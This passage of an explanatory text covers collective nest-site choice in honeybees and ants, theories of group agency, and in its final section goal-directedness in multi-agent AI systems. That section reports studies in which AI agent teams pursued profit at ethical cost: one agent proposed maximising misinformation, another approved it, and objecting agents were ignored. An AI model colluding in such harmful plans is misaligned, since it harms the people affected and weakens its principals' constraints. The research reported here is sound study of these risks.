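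It is less certain that better choices raise survival by that much. The strongest evidence is that far more colonies survived the winter in Seeley's 40-litre hives than in his 15-litre ones. *Population demography of feral honeybee colonies in central European forests* reports a different pattern in German woodland, where only 16 per cent of colonies survived the winter and survival did not differ significantly between new and established ones. About 90 per cent of the colonies there are recent founders, so the comparison probably included few older ones, but a gap as wide as the one near Ithaca should still have been visible.

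A lack of food may be the reason. *Parasites, depredators, and limited resources as potential drivers of winter mortality* estimates that a colony in Germany needs about 15 kilograms of stores for the winter, and reports that surviving colonies had more cropland around them. If most colonies starve regardless of their cavity, choosing the best one does little to help them survive.

The gap between what experiments measure and reproductive success is larger for rock ants. The experiments record which nest a colony picks and how long it takes, but they do not directly measure how many young queens and males the colony later produces.

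### Tuning the quorum and the dances

Kevin Passino and Thomas Seeley (2006) looked for signs of tuning in a simulated honeybee swarm. They varied the quorum and the rate at which dances shorten, and found that the values seen in real bees were close to those that balance speed and accuracy.

The reason for a balance is clear enough for the quorum but less obvious for the dances. The table uses the earlier example of two scouts, whose first dances have 90 circuits for site A and 45 for site B.

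| Circuits lost per return | Scout from A | Scout from B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18 dances, 855 circuits | 9 dances, 225 circuits |
| 15 | 6 dances, 315 circuits | 3 dances, 90 circuits |
| 45 | 2 dances, 135 circuits | 1 dance, 45 circuits |

A's advantage in total advertising varies little with the rate of decline, from 3.8-fold in the first row to 3-fold in the last. But when dances fade slowly, the scout from B is still recruiting on her ninth return, and the swarm takes longer to agree. When dances fade very fast, each site depends on a handful of them, and a good site can drop out by chance. Real bees' dances fade at close to the rate in the middle row.

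Nevai and colleagues describe this simulation as perhaps one of the most biologically realistic of its kind, and list six experimental papers, all on honeybee swarms, that it had been checked against. If modellers choose an unmeasured value to make the simulated swarm behave like a real one, they do so with the real quorum already in place. Any other quorum may then perform worse partly because the model's other values suit the real one. The result would still suggest that the bees' settings work well together, but it would not show that this combination beats very different ones.

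A further difficulty is that the best balance between speed and accuracy depends on how harmful delay is relative to error. In the model by Golman and colleagues, thresholds of 5, 20 and 100 scouts gave correct choices 71, 83 and 92 per cent of the time, and each doubling of a high threshold added about the same delay. If that delay is as harmful as losing 7 percentage points of accuracy, a threshold of 5 is the best of the three. At 5 points, the best threshold is 20, and at 3 points it is 100. Anyone who chooses this weight after seeing the quorum can make almost any quorum look optimal. To rule this out, researchers would have to measure the harm from delay separately, for instance as the fall in winter survival for each day a swarm spends on its branch.

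James Marshall and his co-workers used Pareto optimality, a criterion that does not require deciding how much one goal matters relative to another. A setting is Pareto-optimal if no change to it improves one goal without harming another. In *Noise, cost and speed-accuracy trade-offs* (2006), they modelled rock ant emigrations and concluded that the ants' procedure is probably Pareto-optimal in one respect, since having individuals change their minds more readily could not make the colony more accurate overall without making it slower.

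This result arises because inspections are noisy and take time. Suppose ants judge correctly 70 per cent of the time, and 70 out of 100 have settled in the better nest. If all of them inspect again and act on the new judgement, 21 leave the better nest by mistake and 21 arrive from the worse one, so the extra inspections take time but leave the same number of ants in the better nest.

Pareto optimality is a weaker standard than it sounds. A colony that instantly picked a nest at random would also meet it, because no more accurate method would be as fast. Marshall's result covers only one setting and depends on how noisy and slow real inspections are.

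### Bees that need a less exact choice

A better test is to compare species with different needs, where researchers cannot adjust the model to fit the answer. If selection fitted the honeybee's procedure to the difficulty of finding a good cavity, bees that do not need a cavity should decide differently.

The red dwarf honeybee, *Apis florea*, hangs one small comb from a shaded twig, and there may be millions of suitable twigs within flying distance. Makinson, Oldroyd and colleagues (2011), in *Moving home*, recorded 1,459 dances by 197 scouts on five swarms in Thailand. The dances did not shorten over time, and scouts showed no sign of returning to re-evaluate a site. Many danced again without leaving the swarm.

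*Collective decision-making in honey bees during nest-site selection* (Makinson, 2013) added three swarms of the giant Asian honeybee, *A. dorsata*. Its combs can be more than a metre wide and usually hang from tall trees or buildings, so it has fewer nest sites to choose from than *A. florea*. Makinson thought it might decide more like the cavity-nesting honeybee, but its decision-making fell between that of *A. florea* and the cavity-nesting species.

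| Species | Nest | Do a scout's dances fade? | Do scouts keep leaving the swarm? | Dances just before take-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A. florea* | Small comb on a twig | No | Often not | Many directions |
| *A. dorsata* | Large comb on a tall tree or building | No clear decline | Yes | Mostly within an arc of about 60 degrees |
| *A. mellifera* | Cavity | Yes | Yes | Usually one site |

*A. florea* swarms take only a few hours to decide, then fly roughly in the average direction of the dances and pick a spot on the way. Earlier observers followed two swarms to their new homes, and both left after about a week. Because a swarm can easily leave a bad twig, it gains little from deliberating for days.

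*A. florea* scouts can also copy one another with little risk. Of the 52 changes of direction that Makinson recorded in this species, 11 came straight after a scout had followed another bee's dance, and modelling suggests that such copying greatly speeds up the decision. Copying can lead a swarm to a poor site, as it did in the simulation by List and colleagues, but that danger mostly disappears when nearly every site is good enough.

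In *Deciding on the wing*, Diwold, Schaerf and colleagues (2011) also found, using a model, that how precisely a swarm should decide depends on the sites available. When sites were abundant, an imprecise procedure let swarms decide quickly, and a precise one only slowed them down. But a swarm heading for a single point in space needed its scouts to agree before it left.

The comparison supports the idea that selection shaped the procedure, but three species are a small sample. If precision and nesting needs were independent, the two rankings would still match one time in six. The species are also related, and fading dances may have evolved only once, along with cavity nesting, in which case they count as a single event. The comparison also covers only which behaviours a species has, so it cannot show that a decline of 15 circuits per return is better than one of 10 or 20.

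### When selection acts on the colony

Even strong selection need not produce what is best for the colony, because genes can also spread by helping some of its members at the expense of others. The Price equation, named after George Price, separates the two effects:

change in gene frequency = cov(wᵢ, pᵢ) + average of cov(wᵢⱼ, pᵢⱼ) within colonies

Here wᵢ is the reproductive success of colony *i* relative to the average, and pᵢ is the frequency of the gene in that colony. The symbols with *j* are the same quantities for individual members. A covariance is positive when a higher frequency of the gene goes with higher reproductive success.

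In an invented example with two colonies of equal size, half the members of one colony carry a selfish gene, compared with a tenth in the other. The first colony's success is 0.9 and the second's is 1.1, so the first term is −0.02. Within each colony, carriers outdo non-carriers by 0.2, so the second term is +0.034. The gene therefore rises from 30 to 31.4 per cent of the population, even though it harms colonies. Without the carriers' advantage within colonies, it would fall to 28 per cent.

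*Capturing the superorganism* (Gardner and Grafen, 2009) examines when biologists may treat a group as if it were an agent maximizing its reproductive success. It lists six links that should hold between this view and the Price equation. Roughly, gene frequencies should stay constant when all groups do equally well, and otherwise change according to how each gene is associated with group success. A rare variant should be able to spread if all groups are equally suboptimal, but not if they are all optimal. If no variant can change a population, its groups should be optimal.

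All six links hold for groups of genetically identical members. Four hold if members differ genetically but all have the same expected reproductive success. The other two fail because a better group might need several new variants at once, and rare variants may never end up in the same group. If members differ both genetically and in expected success, none of the six holds.

These conditions are strict, and few insect colonies consist of clones. *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality* (Twyman and Gardner, 2026) extended the theory to colonies with one queen and sterile workers. All six links also hold in these colonies, whether the queen's genes, the workers' genes or both control what the colony does. Where workers' genes play a part, selection can act on them only if the workers are related to the queen, because she passes those genes on. But all six links fail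 if workers reproduce or the colony has several queens, and complete control of reproduction by one queen is known only in some stingless bees and some ants. *Group adaptation, formal darwinism and contextual analysis* adds that the links can be understood in two ways with different implications, so which groups qualify is open to dispute.

Honeybees fail the strict test because workers can lay unfertilized eggs, which develop into males, and each worker would pass on more of her genes through her own sons than through the queen's. Other workers usually destroy these eggs. A worker's relatedness is 0.25 to a son of the queen, 0.375 to a son of a full sister and 0.125 to a son of a half-sister. If ten fathers are equally represented among the workers, her average relatedness to another worker's son is 0.15, so she does better by removing that egg and raising the queen's.

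Gardner and Grafen argue that this policing represses competition almost completely, so most colony traits still make sense as adaptations of the colony. They do not count policing itself as one, because it serves the interests of individual workers and has to exist before colony adaptation can begin. Some conflicts remain, such as the one that can arise between queens and workers over the ratio of males to females.

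Few colony traits involve as little conflict as nest choice. Suppose a worker's genetic benefit from a site is *r* × *W*, where *W* is the number of offspring the queen will produce there and *r* is the worker's relatedness to them. Workers with different fathers may have different values of *r*, but as long as *r* is positive, the site with the highest *W* is best for all of them. A worker might gain by staying behind with a sister queen instead of leaving with her mother, but once she is in the swarm, she and the other workers should prefer the same cavity. The argument is weaker for ant colonies with several queens, because a split that harms the colony as a whole could still benefit one queen's offspring.

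Seeley and Buhrman gave swarms a choice of five nest boxes, partly to judge how closely a swarm resembles a single organism. But good performance alone does not show that a swarm is adapted as a group. Under Gardner and Grafen's definitions, a group can perform well by accident, and a group adaptation can fall short of the optimum because selection has not had enough time.

### Local improvements and past conditions

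Selection works by small changes to what already exists, so a species can keep a procedure that a designer would replace. Makinson suggests that the honeybee's temporary cluster on a branch may be an example. *A. florea* can cluster near its old nest and stay if the place is good, whereas a cavity-nesting swarm has to move again and uses up food while it decides. It could in principle choose its cavity before leaving home, and its scouts do begin searching before then. But the cluster may not be an example if it has some other benefit, such as getting thousands of bees and a queen together before a long flight.

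Selection also weakens as a setting nears its best value. In the earlier example of two nests worth 10 and 9 units, with each signal reducing the payoff by 0.02 units, the best rule was to stop at a lead of 2. Leads of 1, 3 and 4 all come within about half a per cent of its payoff. Chance can easily outweigh such small differences, especially in a small population. A colony may therefore perform close to the optimum even if its quorum is some way from the calculated best value, and an exact match would be surprising.

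Finally, selection can only have adapted bees to conditions their ancestors met. Loftus, Smith and Seeley (2016), in *How Honey Bee Colonies Survive in the Wild*, followed colonies without mite treatment for two years and found that those in 42-litre hives survived better than those in hives of up to 168 litres. The small-hive colonies swarmed more and had fewer *Varroa* mites. The experiment cannot isolate the effect of hive size, because the researchers also took steps to prevent swarming in the large hives. These mites spread to the western honeybee only in the twentieth century, too recently to explain its preference for cavities of about 40 litres. That preference may now help colonies for a reason unrelated to its origin.

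In the German forests, only about one colony in ten survives a full year, and swarms escaping from beekeepers' hives replace those that die. Most of these bees descend from colonies whose keepers chose their nests for them, so selection for choosing good nest sites may be weaker there than in the past.

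## Whether the colony itself has a goal

Natural selection can fit something to a purpose without giving it a goal. Cactus spines evolved because they keep grazing animals away, but a cactus does nothing when a goat approaches. By contrast, when a colony needs a home, its scouts inspect several sites, the colony usually moves into a good one, and it sometimes redirects the move if a better nest appears late. It behaves as if it were maximizing the quality of its home, although no ant or bee needs to compare the options. Is the colony pursuing a goal, or is that only a convenient way to describe what its members do?

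Whether the colony has a goal does not depend on whether individual insects have goals. A scout may well be trying to find a good cavity. But no scout chooses the best of all the sites that hundreds of scouts have found, so if anything has the goal of choosing the best site, it is the colony.

### When a system counts as an agent

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gives the most permissive answer in *True Believers* (1981). In his "intentional stance", an observer treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. On Dennett's view, if this method reliably predicts much of a system's behaviour, the system really does have beliefs and desires. His *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) adds that this holds "whatever its innards".

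Dennett excludes cases where the method adds nothing. Supposing that a lectern wants to stay where it is, for example, predicts only what everybody already knew. A swarm passes this test, because someone who assumed that the swarms on Appledore Island wanted a 40-litre cavity would have predicted four of their five choices without knowing which scouts found which box, or when. *Hierarchical Agency*, an online discussion of agents made up of smaller agents, similarly distinguishes an ant colony from a random crowd, which is easier to predict from its individual members.

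Dennett also argues that such patterns are real. He imagines Martians who can calculate the path of every particle in a stockbroker's body. They would predict the order to buy shares but miss that countless other finger movements could have placed the same order. Similarly, many different sequences of discoveries and dances lead a swarm to the same box.

However, people also predict an alarm clock without knowing how it works, by assuming that it does what its maker designed it to do. Dennett calls this the design stance, and it predicts most of what swarms do as well as the intentional stance does. The intentional stance is worth using only if a colony's choices are consistent in the way a rational agent's would be, and some are. In one experiment, an unattractive third nest changed the preferences of lone acorn ants but not of whole colonies, so the colonies chose more consistently.

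In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, Christian List makes a similar remark about companies, which he says may fit the economist's model of a rational, self-interested agent better than any human does. List, who also worked on the simulated swarm with adjustable scouts, requires more for agency than good predictions. An agent must have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on both. According to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), List and Philip Pettit treat these conditions as necessary and jointly sufficient. They have in mind groups such as companies, trade unions and churches.

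List argues that if the theories that best explain firms or states must treat them as agents, that is a provisional reason to think they really are agents. Cooperation alone is not enough to make a group an agent. Workers on strike produce a joint effect, but the individual workers remain the agents.

Sceptics can use this standard to argue that a colony has no goal. Researchers in the tradition of Deneubourg and Pasteels explain colony behaviour by how workers respond to local information, and rarely need to mention a colony's goal. If dancing, quitting and the quorum account for where a swarm goes, the swarm looks more like the strikers than the firm. Some philosophers distrust any talk of goals in biology. *Agential thinking* recounts Peter Godfrey-Smith's charge that biologists who see agents in evolution suffer from "Darwinian paranoia", and Dennett's reply that Godfrey-Smith gave little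 argument for it.

A complete account of the individual insects would not by itself show that the colony has no goal, just as a complete account of a person's neurons would not show that the person has none. The sceptic also has to show that the colony-level description predicts nothing further. Gardner (2019) similarly argues that the concept of an agent is justified in science by its usefulness, above all in suggesting hypotheses that experiments can test.

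Samir Okasha's key requirement is unity of purpose, according to Robert Wilson's review of Okasha's 2018 book, *Agents and Goals in Evolution*. An organism's traits must have evolved because they contribute to one overall goal, its fitness. Groups seldom qualify because their members have selfish interests, and Okasha accepts only those that resemble superorganisms. In red fire ants, for example, workers with one genotype decapitate queens with another, and it would be strange to call this a goal of the colony.

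Wilson objects that hardly any organism would pass a strict version of this test, since genes within one body can also conflict, and that people often act without unity too. If unity comes in degrees, a colony can be more unified for one task than for another. A honeybee swarm choosing a cavity is highly unified because its workers all do best in the same home. This unity of purpose makes it reasonable to describe the swarm as an agent, but it doesn't show whether anything inside the swarm functions as a belief or a desire.

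### The swarm as a learning program

Soma, Bouteiller and colleagues (2024), in *The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent*, give the most exact argument that a swarm is one agent. In their simplified model, each scout assesses her site, dances in proportion to its quality, and then adopts whichever site she first sees another bee advertise. She copies blindly, without comparing that site with her own. The shares of support nevertheless change in an orderly way:

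change in π_a = π_a(q_a − v) / v

Here π_a is the share of scouts that support site *a*, q_a is the site's average assessed quality on a scale from 0 to 1, and v is the average quality across all scouts. Sites better than the current average gain support, and the rest lose it.

Suppose 60 of 100 scouts support site A, of quality 0.4, and 40 support site B, of quality 0.8. Then

v = 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.56

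change in π_B = 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.56) / 0.56 = 0.17

B's share rises from 40 to 57 per cent in one round because B's supporters dance more in total. A's supporters produce 60 × 0.4 = 24 units of dancing and B's produce 32, so a bee that copies the first dance she meets has a 57 per cent chance of joining B. After three more rounds, B has 91 per cent.

A reinforcement learning program can learn by trial and error which of two options gives better rewards. It becomes more likely to repeat choices that bring rewards. Soma and colleagues define one such rule, called Maynard-Cross Learning. After the program chooses an option and receives a reward r, it raises that option's probability π by (r/v)(1 − π) and lowers every other option's probability by r/v times its current value.

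Start the program with the same probabilities, 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. When it tries A, B's probability falls by 0.286. When it tries B, B's probability rises by 0.857. The average change is

0.4 × 0.857 − 0.6 × 0.286 = 0.17

which is the change in the swarm. A single trial would be far too large a step, since one success with B would push its probability to 1.26. The program must either learn in much smaller steps or average many trials. The swarm averages 100 trials at once, one for each scout.

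The equivalence is exact only for an infinite population whose members mix thoroughly. Soma and colleagues simulated finite swarms choosing among ten sites. With 500 scouts, the swarm followed the equation closely and found the best site, but much smaller swarms often settled on a worse one. The scouts did not have to mix very widely, since sampling the dances of five others was enough.

The omissions matter more for real bees. The model has no stop signals and no quorum. It also has no independent discovery of sites once copying begins, so a site that loses its last supporter can never return. Simulated swarms reached the best site sooner than with blind copying when each scout compared her own assessment with another's and switched only if the other's was higher. They were also faster when scouts copied a dancer with a probability equal to the quality of the site the dancer had found, except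 when every site was poor. Bees may do without such rules because blind copying requires no comparison and no exchange of numbers.

### The same equation with different parts

A swarm and a program change in the same way but work differently. To run the learning rule one trial at a time, Soma's group had to make the program keep a running average of its past rewards as an estimate of v. A swarm contains no such estimate, and division by v happens because all the dances compete for the same followers. The modelled swarm also doesn't store how good each site is, since each scout's assessment affects one round of dancing and then disappears.

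The equation also has other interpretations. Adding the change to π_a gives a new share of π_a × q_a / v, a standard formula in two other fields.

| Symbol | Swarm | Learning program | Evolving population | Bayesian reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π_a | Share of scouts for site *a* | Probability of choosing *a* | Share of type *a* | Prior probability of hypothesis *a* |
| q_a | Average assessed quality | Average reward | Average fitness | Probability of the evidence if *a* is true |
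| v | Average over all scouts | Average reward overall | Average fitness overall | Overall probability of the evidence |

*A phylogeny of agents* observes that an economist, a biologist and a cognitive scientist can watch the same ants and each see a different kind of agent. The third column of meanings is a problem for the view that the equation makes a swarm an agent, because any population evolving by natural selection would then be an agent too. Okasha warns against this step. He holds that treating the products of selection as agents is often justified, but that treating selection itself as an agent tends to cause confusion.

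The last column explains part of the appeal of calling a colony a "Bayesian superorganism", the term used by Hunt and co-workers. On this view, a colony's foraging combines earlier expectations with new evidence as Bayes' rule prescribes, through pheromone trails and contacts between ants. That could be a good description of how the colony's effort shifts. Saying that the colony holds beliefs is a stronger claim, and it may be the individual ants that do the calculating. Soma and colleagues note that Hunt's group treats individual ants as learners too.

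*Active Inferants* (Friedman, Tschantz and colleagues, 2021) makes the distinction explicit. It simulated ants using active inference, a theory in which an organism infers the state of its surroundings and picks actions that should bring about the sensations it prefers. Between 10 and 70 ants foraged in a T-shaped maze, where the food switched arms every 500 steps. Each ant made its own inferences, and the model included none for the colony. The ants preferred denser pheromone. Because they laid it only on the way home from food, following it helped them find food again. Friedman and colleagues scored the colony by the number of round trips to the food, which was not among any ant's preferences.

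Even an observer who accepts the swarm as a learning agent has to decide what it is trying to maximize. The shares in Soma's equation stop changing when every site still in use has the same quality. With nest sites, this normally happens when only the best one is still in use. With flower patches that get worse as more bees arrive, it happens when every bee gets the same return. In the earlier example of 80 foragers on two patches, equal returns left the colony with 7 per cent less sugar than it could have collected. A colony that followed the equation would reach that split and stay at it, so it would be wrong to say that its goal is to collect as much as possible.

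### What could stand for a site

List's conditions require a state that encodes how things are. For a swarm, the obvious candidate is the number of scouts at each site, which generally rises with the site's quality. This number also affects what the swarm does next. The researchers showed this by spreading scouts over five adjacent boxes, which delayed take-off. A representation must also be able to be wrong, and this one is wrong when a poor site attracts many scouts because they found it early.

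The number of scouts at a site measures support for it, and quality is only one cause of support. A site could also have many scouts because it is close or easy to find, or because scouts found it early. The colony also stops responding to this number. Rock ants that had begun carrying nestmates to a new nest continued after Pratt removed the ants already there.

Another question is what makes the number *about* a particular tree. Dennett raises the same problem for the thermostat. Its internal state concerns the temperature of a room only because of how someone has wired it up, and the same device could control the water level in a tank. If it gained eyes, a knowledge of geography and the ability to buy its own fuel, it could do fewer and fewer other jobs. Soma's equation resembles the simple thermostat, since it would work equally well for robots choosing a floor colour. A real swarm has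 richer connections to the site, through dances that point to it and scouts that lead the swarm there.

The second condition, a state that encodes how the agent would like things to be, is harder to meet. Unlike a thermostat, which has a dial, a swarm has no single place where its preference for roomy cavities is set. Each scout has her own preference, which shows in how long she dances. List's definition doesn't require a desire to be in one place, so hundreds of similar preferences might do. But then the preference for a roomy cavity already belongs to the scouts, and the colony contributes only the comparison between sites.

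### Obstacles, losses and new means

Reaching the same end state repeatedly is weak evidence that a colony has a goal, because a ball in a bowl also returns to the bottom when someone pushes it. For a more demanding test, an experimenter can put an obstacle in the colony's way, remove some of its members, or make its usual method useless and see whether it finds another.

Argentine ants did well on the first test, since most colonies found the best remaining path after researchers blocked their route through the maze. A colony that had the goal of finding the shortest route should also switch to a new short cut when the old path stays open, but lock-in usually kept colonies on the old path. A model of ants that follow pheromone predicts this failure, while the assumption that the colony seeks the shortest route does not.

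Colonies also tolerate losses. In the desert trials, swarms agreed on a nest box just as quickly when researchers removed every scout that had visited both boxes. The effect of a loss depends on how the insects recruit. Jeanson and colleagues point out that removing a scout ant does little harm once she has laid a trail, because the recruits respond to the trail. If she has to guide the recruits in person, losing her early could change the outcome. They also noted in 2012 that most work on robustness to such losses had used models.

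However, a group can survive losses without making any collective decision. In the cockroach model of Jeanson and colleagues, when one of two shelters is ten times as attractive as the other, about 90 per cent of the insects will be in it at any time, even if they ignore one another. Removing half the insects leaves that percentage unchanged.

Interaction between group members can override their individual preferences. A forest tent caterpillar on its own strongly prefers nutritionally balanced food to unbalanced food. But Jeanson and colleagues report that groups choose between the two at random, because the caterpillars follow one another's silk to the first food that any of them finds.

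A better version of the second test would therefore look for compensation, where the remaining members change their behavior to make up for the loss. If a honeybee hive lost many of its nectar receivers, for example, foragers would wait longer to unload and respond with tremble dances that recruit replacements, although no bee had counted the workforce. This kind of regulation would distinguish the hive from the independent cockroaches, but not from a thermostat.

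Colonies have mixed results on the third test, which is the most informative. Rock ants moving to a distant nest lead more tandem runs, and some lead reverse runs when a move has too few carriers. These are different means to the same end, but all belong to a fixed repertoire that selection could have shaped for such situations. The maze was a less familiar problem, and nearly all the colonies that kept clear trails solved even the version that went against their tendency to follow edges.

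In that case, assuming the colony wanted to reach the food gave a better prediction than the standard trail-following rule. But the researchers suspected that each ant's own sense of direction kept it heading for the food. If so, the goal may have been the ants' rather than the colony's.

Nest choice is a better place to look for a goal that only the colony has, because automatic doors can ensure that no ant compares two nests. An experimenter could first measure how individual scouts search, recruit and quit in ordinary moves, and use those measurements to simulate a colony. The experimenter could then remove most of the ants that support the better nest partway through a real move. If the rules measured in ordinary moves fully explain the colony's behaviour, the real colony should drift towards the worse nest as often as the simulated one does. If the remaining ants instead delay carrying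 and search again, and do so only when the colony could otherwise end up in a worse nest, the experimenter could have predicted this from a colony-level goal but not from the measured rules.

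## Goal-directedness in AI systems with many components

Many AI systems now consist of several language models that exchange messages, use software tools and keep notes in shared files. If such a system reliably brings about some result, where is the goal? *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (2026) describes centralized systems, in which one agent plans the work for the rest; decentralized systems, in which agents interact as equals; and hybrids of the two. In a centralized system, the obvious place to look for the goal is the planner's instructions, but a decentralized system may have no such place.

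Rock ant colonies chose the better nest even though no ant compared nests. Similarly, inspecting every component of an AI system and finding none that pursues a certain goal does not show that the whole system lacks that goal.

Not every collection of components acquires a goal. For example, cockroaches that crowd under the better shelter while ignoring one another have no collective goal.

### A goal that neither part has

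The simplest AI example is an actor-critic program, a common design in reinforcement learning with two parts. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor picks the action with the highest prediction. The critic's objective is accuracy, so it would do equally well by correctly predicting failure, while the actor's objective is a high prediction, even if it is wrong.

Suppose button A pays out 30 per cent of the time and button B 70 per cent. A trained critic predicts 0.3 and 0.7, and the actor presses B, the button with the higher prediction. If someone reverses the payouts, the critic learns the new figures and the actor moves to A. Together they pursue the reward, although neither has it as an objective. If someone freezes the critic's predictions before the reversal, the actor keeps pressing B.

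In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) count a group as one agent if treating it as a single goal-directed agent correctly predicts its behavior, including after someone changes its circumstances. They prove that a one-step actor-critic program meets this criterion. When someone changes the rewards or the effects of the actions, a model with a single reward-maximizing agent makes the same predictions as a model with a separate actor and critic. The single-agent model has no critic, so it cannot predict the result of tampering with the critic.

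They also proved a condition that rules out such an agent. Roughly, the whole is not an agent in any interesting sense if each part's rule stays the same whatever happens to the rest of the system, and the description of the whole includes everything the parts respond to. By this strict standard, a swarm whose scouts follow fixed rules would probably not count as an agent, however well it chose. If small cavities suddenly became better for survival, the scouts would keep dancing for large ones until natural selection changed the rule.

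Between these extremes, a group can resemble an agent to varying degrees. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in all, that voted on how much to pollute. They altered the citizens' preferences and tried to predict each country's new pollution level by treating the country as one agent with its own preferences. Compared with assuming that nothing had changed, this method cut the prediction error by 95 per cent when each country chose the level with the greatest combined benefit to its citizens, and by 89 per cent under median voting. When one randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the method increased the error by 9 per cent.

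The citizens were the same each time, so the difference in results came from the voting rule. The 95 per cent figure is less surprising than it looks, because the sum of the citizens' preferences has exactly the mathematical form that the researchers assumed for a country.

### Biases that appear in a population

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested populations of 24 agents, each population made up of copies of one language model. In each game, two randomly chosen agents picked a name from a list. They gained 100 points each if the names matched and lost 50 if they did not. An agent could see only its last five games, and its instructions did not mention a wider population. When the list held ten letters, each population still settled on one of them, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models. Populations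 of 200 also reached agreement.

No letter was better than another, so the result resembles ants settling on one of two equal branches of a bridge. But the outcome was less random than it was for the ants. Given a choice between Q and M, a Llama 3.1 model with an empty memory chose M in 50.8 per cent of 10,000 trials, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. But populations of the same model favoured M. The table shows how the model's choices depended on what was in its memory.

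| Games in memory | Chance of choosing M next |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Played Q, partner played M | 95% |
| Played M, partner played Q | 0.5% |
| Played Q against M, then M against Q | 55% |
| Played M against Q, then Q against M | 85% |

The last two figures add up to 140 per cent, but they would add up to 100 if the model treated the names alike. By the third game, agents chose M 56 per cent of the time. An agent that succeeds with a name almost always uses it again, so M's small lead grew.

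The single model was therefore biased, but only in its response to certain histories, so a test with an empty memory could not reveal the bias. A more thorough test of one agent could, but with ten names a five-game memory can take ten billion forms, and the agents' interactions determine which ones occur. This is a more practical reason to test whole systems than the ant example provides.

Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the rejected name. The share of these agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the name. Agents in a settled population remember only successes with the old name, so lock-in is enough to explain their resistance, even though it may look as if the population is defending a goal.

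Similar effects occur with opinions. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) describes populations of identical agents in which each agent learned all the others' opinions before choosing one of two positions. A population that started evenly split consistently moved to the same side. With some pairs of opinions, an uneven start could lead it to the other side.

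Agents can also influence one another through what they leave behind, as trail-laying ants do. Jones and Hauert (2026), in *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, gave three agents a shared text store whose contents steadily decayed. The agents had no memory between turns except what they found in messages and the store. They cooperated without being told to, worked out ways to manage the store, and kept long narratives going by rewriting them. Someone who examined only the models in a system like this would miss most of what directs their activity. If the store held an unfinished plan, newly installed models might well continue it.

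### More than the sum of the agents

Some researchers have tried to measure how far a group differs from a collection of individuals. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025), ten agents each guessed a number, and their guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate and did not know how many agents there were. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

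Identical agents do badly when their guesses must add up to a target. If the target is 300 and all ten agents guess 25, the total is 250. If all ten then add 10, the total rises to 350. The group does better when some agents make large changes and others keep their guesses the same.

Riedl looked for synergy, which is information that several parts provide together but not separately. Imagine a lamp that is on when exactly one of two switches is up. Knowing the position of one switch does not help anyone guess whether the lamp is on, but knowing both settles it. One of the tests for synergy in the guessing game calculates

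S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

where V is the group's error, Xₖ is agent k's guess and I is the amount of information that one quantity gives about another. S is positive if the group's error predicts its own next value better than the separate guesses do when their contributions are added up.

Each of three conditions had 200 groups. In the first, agents received only the rules; in the second, they also received a made-up personality; in the third, they received a personality and an instruction to think about what the others might do. Average synergy was above zero in all three. The agents' guesses, taken three at a time, helped predict the group's next error only in the third condition, which suggests that those groups had settled into a stable pattern. Yet the success rate did not differ significantly between conditions. Neither synergy nor overlap between the agents' information predicted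 success on its own, but groups with more of both did better.

The evidence for synergy comes from pooling the groups. Only about 3.5 per cent of them were individually significant on the S test at the 5 per cent level, no more than chance would produce. The pooled tests were highly significant, and several other estimation methods gave consistent results, so the effect is probably real but small in any one group.

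Synergy also differs from pursuing a goal. The groups that received only the rules showed synergy while their guesses swung back and forth. A group can also pursue a goal with little synergy. When 20 scouts have all accepted the same cavity, their reports mostly repeat one another, and S subtracts that repeated information many times over. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, recommend such measures for model components, agent teams and people working with AI. They acknowledge that theory does not determine what counts as a part, which outcome to predict or what period to cover. Within one language model, a part could be a neuron, a layer or something in between.

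### Teams that lose a constraint

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), at Anthropic and elsewhere, compared single agents with teams on more realistic work in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They used ten consultancy tasks and two software tasks in which the most profitable solution was harmful. In one software task, the agents had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one, so a program could save money by missing cases.

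With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored higher than single agents on business goals and lower on ethics. In the consultancy tasks, the researchers measured ethics against Anthropic's published principles for its models, and teams scored 2.9 points lower on a seven-point scale. Single agents refused more often, and refusals scored well, but the gap was still 2.3 points when refusals were excluded. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing whether a team or a single agent had written them also preferred those from single agents.

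The transcripts suggest two causes. Managers divided the work into narrow tasks, and agents that handled only a cost forecast or a web search rarely considered the wider effects. Agents that did object often had no influence, because other agents stopped emailing them. In one software run, an agent proposed a way to recommend as much misinformation as possible, and a second agent approved it even though it had written a more balanced program itself.

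The researchers gave the teams the business goal at the start, so the teams did not acquire a new goal. Instead, a constraint that the model followed when working alone had much less effect on the team. This is good evidence that testing components individually is not enough, but it only weakly supports the idea that groups form goals of their own.

The result also depends on the model. With the later Opus 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared in the consultancy and sepsis tasks but stayed the same in the news task. Two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap. Better training of the individual model therefore only sometimes carries over to the team.

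### A score for the whole system

An observer who wants to know whether a team has a goal could ignore its parts and measure its behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's intentional stance into a number called maximum-entropy goal-directedness. The analyst proposes a goal and builds a model that achieves it to some degree but is otherwise as random as possible. The score is how much better the best such model predicts the system's choices than random guessing does:

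score = average of [log(probability under the model) − log(1 / number of options)]

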